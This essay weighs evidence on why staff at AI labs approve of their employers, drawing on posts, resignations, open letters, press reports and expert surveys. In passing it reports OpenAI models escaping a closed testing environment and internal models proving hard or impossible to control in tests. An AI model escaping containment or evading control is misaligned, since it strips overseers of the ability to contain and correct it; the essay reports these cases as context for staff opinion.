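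He was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He felt worse about the future when he imagined AI development without Anthropic, but he warned that anyone imagining this should also consider what its staff would do instead. Critics say the company already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, and if it didn't exist, those people would work elsewhere.

In the same post, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future. He thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would cause this, and that no company had an adequate plan to prevent it. Someone can hold these views and still approve of the company if somebody else would build the technology anyway, which he called the only viable justification for trying.

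His approval came before his first day at work, which is moderate evidence of entry selection. It would be stronger evidence if he had published it before accepting the job, because the prospect of the job may already have influenced him. He also knew people at Anthropic and admired their work before he joined. His fear of extinction has a much longer record, because he spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy investigating the risks of advanced AI. His earlier writing is a good baseline for detecting whether working at a lab makes him worry less.

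By April 2026, Carlsmith had posted three essays and two talks since the announcement, most of them about how AI systems should think and behave. The most relevant one, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, was published four months after he joined. In it, he still wanted governments and companies to be able to slow AI development when safety requires it. He thought it reasonable to make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards, a rule that would burden his employer.

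So his public position on restraint had not noticeably softened. This is weak evidence against rapid belief change, because four months is a short time and a well-known writer may be reluctant to contradict himself. We also can't tell from it whether he has changed his mind about Anthropic, since a person can want stricter rules for every lab while coming to think better of one.

The essay also contains an example that shows where bias could enter without making anyone less afraid of AI. Two countries are deciding whether to rush to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. The risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose that you would win if you rushed, and let q be the probability that the rival will rush. If you hold back, the risk is

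60q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 50q per cent,

which exceeds 50 only when q is above 0.8. If we consider only the risk of extinction, rushing is therefore justified only if you are at least 80 per cent sure that the rival will rush.

The same reasoning applies to companies. An employee whose shares gain value when the company stays ahead has a motive to overestimate how reckless its rivals are. That employee could keep all of Carlsmith's fears about the technology and still approve of the company for a bad reason.

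### Who stays away from OpenAI

The most direct testimony about selection is a comment by an OpenAI employee, who writes as leogao, on Vojta Kovarik's post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. Kovarik argues that a company could take a risk that its staff would reject if they understood it. One way this could happen is entry selection. If the company hires only people who think the risk is acceptably low, its whole staff will sincerely support taking it. Kovarik wanted to know which such mechanisms operate inside AI companies and how much each matters.

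In a reply, leogao called selective hiring "very real", saying that many people who take the risk of extinction seriously refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave. The comment gives no percentages, but leogao estimates that the "vast majority" of OpenAI staff don't regard extinction from advanced AI as a serious possibility, and that probably a majority don't take the prospect of human-level AI seriously either.

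This is moderately strong evidence that both entry selection and selective leaving affect opinion at OpenAI. An employee who knows people worried about extinction would hear about the job offers they turned down, which a survey of current staff would miss. But leogao introduced the comment as a guess, and nobody at a company of thousands knows what most colleagues think. People's views on extinction are also only part of why they think a company is net positive or not. Someone who ignores the subject might still think OpenAI does harm by destroying jobs.

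A former OpenAI engineer wrote that safety mattered more there than readers of its online critics might guess, but that the company focused on practical risks. That fits leogao's remark that safety research gets more support if it improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure.

OpenAI's growth is another reason to expect that who joins matters more there than how working there changes them. According to leogao, the company had roughly doubled in size every year. At that rate, at least half the staff have been there less than a year, and no more than an eighth have been there over three years. Newcomers also don't all absorb one culture, since leogao described former Google and Amazon employees who cluster together and keep their old habits.

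One reader could not understand how people who work together every day and see the same evidence could disagree so much about extinction. leogao considered this normal, because most people treat their job as a job and care more about their families and pleasant colleagues than about settling philosophical disagreements. If leogao is right, immersion has not produced agreement about extinction at OpenAI. Many employees may also have no considered opinion about whether the company is net positive, and a survey would record approval they had barely thought about.

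leogao guessed that money no longer drives many senior people, because highly capable people who care mainly about money leave after a few years to retire or start companies. The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches a similar conclusion from outside the labs in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He accepts that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have encouraged some of its recklessness, but the more he talks to people connected with the labs, the more he attributes such behaviour to a belief in futurist ideas.

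These impressions are only weak evidence against the idea that pay changes employees' beliefs. People who don't feel motivated by money can still be biased by it, and Newport doesn't establish whether staff arrived with their futurist ideas or acquired them at work. His account also seems to conflict with leogao's claim that most OpenAI staff don't take human-level AI seriously, though both could be right if a small group of believers makes the important decisions.

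Another commenter found it worrying that employees at many AI companies each believe their own company would use power better than whichever company replaced it. These employees can't all work for the most responsible lab, although several labs could be better than their likely replacements. Sorting, pay and immersion would each make people favour their own employer, so the pattern doesn't help us choose between these explanations.

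### What leavers say they believed

People who resign can tell us how their opinion changed, but they usually describe their original opinion from memory. Several safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 said they had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human level. If they remember correctly, they once had that confidence, so a survey on their first day would have counted them as approving.

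Their resignations were selective leaving, but their beliefs changed first. This is fairly good evidence that working at a lab can lower people's opinion of it. Pay is an unlikely cause, because it gave them a reason to keep believing. OpenAI's conduct is a more likely one. The company had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI, and a commentator wrote that this promise helped recruit many people and that OpenAI broke it. Breaking such a promise would be a good reason for employees to think less of the company.

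Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left in 2024 but wrote that he was confident the company would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". If he meant it, people don't always leave because they have stopped believing in the company. But OpenAI was then still pressing departing employees not to criticise it, so his statement is weak evidence of what he believed.

A critic of OpenAI described a friend whose opinion seems to have changed as we would expect if pay or immersion had influenced it. While working there, the friend thought carefully about the ethics of the job and concluded that the work was good for safety. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had dismissed. The critic concluded that it is very hard to see such a job accurately while you are in it.

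If nothing else had changed, this would be good evidence that the job had been sustaining the friend's belief. But this is one second-hand story from someone hostile to the company, and the friend may have learned something new after leaving. We also don't know whether the friend still owned shares, so we can't tell whether the belief had depended on money or colleagues.

The most widely reported resignation came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's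 valuation.

Coxon's case is useful because he had worked at both companies. If people's opinions depended only on their shares, he should have thought well of Anthropic while waiting for his to vest. But one exception doesn't tell us much about everyone else, because an employee whose doubts faded as the vesting date approached would have no reason to announce it.

His public statements also don't establish what he believed when he joined either company. The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprint of an interview with TIME, reports that no single breakthrough made him leave, but that he had concluded AI development was speeding up and was not under control. Without an earlier record, we can't tell whether he joined with confidence and lost it, or always had doubts and finally acted on them.

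His comparison of the two workforces may be better evidence than his resignation. TechSpot quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized" what is at stake for civilisation. He says people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. His description of OpenAI agrees with leogao's.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI both own valuable shares, so the greater worry about AI risk at Anthropic is moderate evidence that something other than pay has shaped what staff believe. The simplest explanation is who joined. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and people with the same concern had an obvious reason to follow them. Immersion could also have contributed, by passing the founders' concern on to recruits who didn't already share it.

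### Staff who stay and sound the alarm

Nolan reports that two senior employees who stayed at Anthropic supported parts of Coxon's statement. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on making its models behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

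If Marks is right that senior staff are more worried, that counts somewhat against the idea that money makes people deny the danger, since senior staff usually own more shares and so have more reason to find the technology reassuring. But it doesn't show whether selection or evidence made them worried. Early recruits to a company founded over safety were probably more worried from the start, and many of them are now senior. Senior staff may also see more alarming evidence. Marks's remark is also only one safety researcher's impression, and he may know mostly senior people who share his concerns.

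Neither man said that Anthropic should not exist. As Carlsmith's post shows, someone can believe there is a serious risk of extinction and still think the company reduces it. Owning shares could distort their view of the company's effect on the risk without changing their view that the risk is serious. Admitting the danger can even support the case for the company, if staff believe the technology is so dangerous that a careful lab must lead.

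Far more employees signed a public letter in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, while Nolan reports more than 1,300. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier signed a call to prohibit superintelligent AI until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely.

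Slower development could reduce the value of the signatories' shares, so the letter is good evidence that a financial stake does not stop large numbers of staff from supporting restraint. However, a rule that slowed every lab would hurt each lab less than slowing down alone. The 1,300 signatories, who came from several companies, were also at most a modest share of those companies' staff, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by November. We don't know how many of the others disagreed, never saw the letter or feared for their careers.

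Most recently, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing more than two dozen sources, that internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed they could be safely released. The sources said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others say the companies should stop training new models altogether.

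This belief goes against financial interest, because a company earns more from a model it can sell. The article appeared on 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when its staff had a lot of money in shares and could sell few of them. If having more to gain reliably made employees more optimistic about their company's products, such doubts should have been rare. The sources attributed their doubts to what happened in tests, so the article is moderate evidence that staff learn from what they see at work, even when it is unwelcome.

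The number of doubters is much less certain. If only 1 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had these doubts, that would be 53 people, enough to supply two dozen sources on their own. Some of Mills's sources worked outside the companies, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented people do.

The report is also about whether a model is safe to release, and an employee can think it isn't while still believing that the company is net positive. A careful company would withhold a dangerous model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may hold back even when that is costly, and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. An employee who saw the company do this could think more highly of it even if they thought less of the model.

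Some employees did doubt the companies themselves. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits before safety. Those criticisms matter more for judging whether a lab is net positive, because much of the case for a careful lab depends on its leaders giving up money when safety requires it. Even so, a person could distrust the executives and still prefer them to a competitor's.

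### Surveys that record the employer

Large surveys aren't limited to people who want to speak to the press, but few report results by employer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey responses collected in summer 2024 from 4,260 people who had published AI research. About 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

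Researchers in firms were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But they were also more likely to name hype (7 per cent, compared with 4 per cent elsewhere) or jobs (9 per cent, compared with 7 per cent) as their single greatest worry. Almost none of them named environmental harm, compared with 2 per cent of researchers in universities and research organisations.

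One survey question was whether AI companies should need explicit permission from the original creators before training models on their text or images. The companies have a direct financial interest in the answer. Among academics, 47 per cent said yes, compared with 43 per cent of researchers in industry, a difference that was not statistically significant. If pay or selection strongly aligned researchers' opinions with their employers' interests, we would expect a larger gap.

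However, many firms that employ AI researchers don't train large models, and their staff gain nothing from free training data. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report separate results for frontier labs, where the gap could be much larger. Even a large gap would fit both explanations, because they surveyed each person only once.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers. The experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's average.

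| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

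Industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the 0.3-point difference could easily be chance in groups this small. They were also less likely than academics to think safety work wastes time. Industry staff and safety researchers differed by 2 points on catastrophic risks, a gap far too large to be likely by chance. Opinions therefore differed much more by what people worked on than by whether they worked in industry or a university.

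As with the bankers and physiotherapists, selection may matter more between careers than within one. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and people who think the risks are exaggerated are unlikely to apply. But Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Studying those ideas may have made people more worried, or people who were already worried may have chosen to study them.

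The same survey asked how soon people wanted AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. In industry, 36 per cent wanted it as fast as possible, compared with 23 per cent of academics. The industry percentages fit a sample of 14 people, 5 of whom gave this answer, so one different answer would have moved the result by 7 points. This is very weak evidence that industry staff are keener on speed, and it doesn't show whether they were keen before they joined.

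The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions are about what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies respond. In June 2026, AIWI was still collecting answers and promised to publish a report.

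The results could show how far employees' public statements differ from their private concerns. They are unlikely to show whether staff think their company is net positive, or whether they thought so before they joined. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies. It collects no identifying information unless people volunteer their contact details, which it stores separately from their answers. That should encourage honesty, but it prevents researchers from comparing a person's answers now with their answers in two years.
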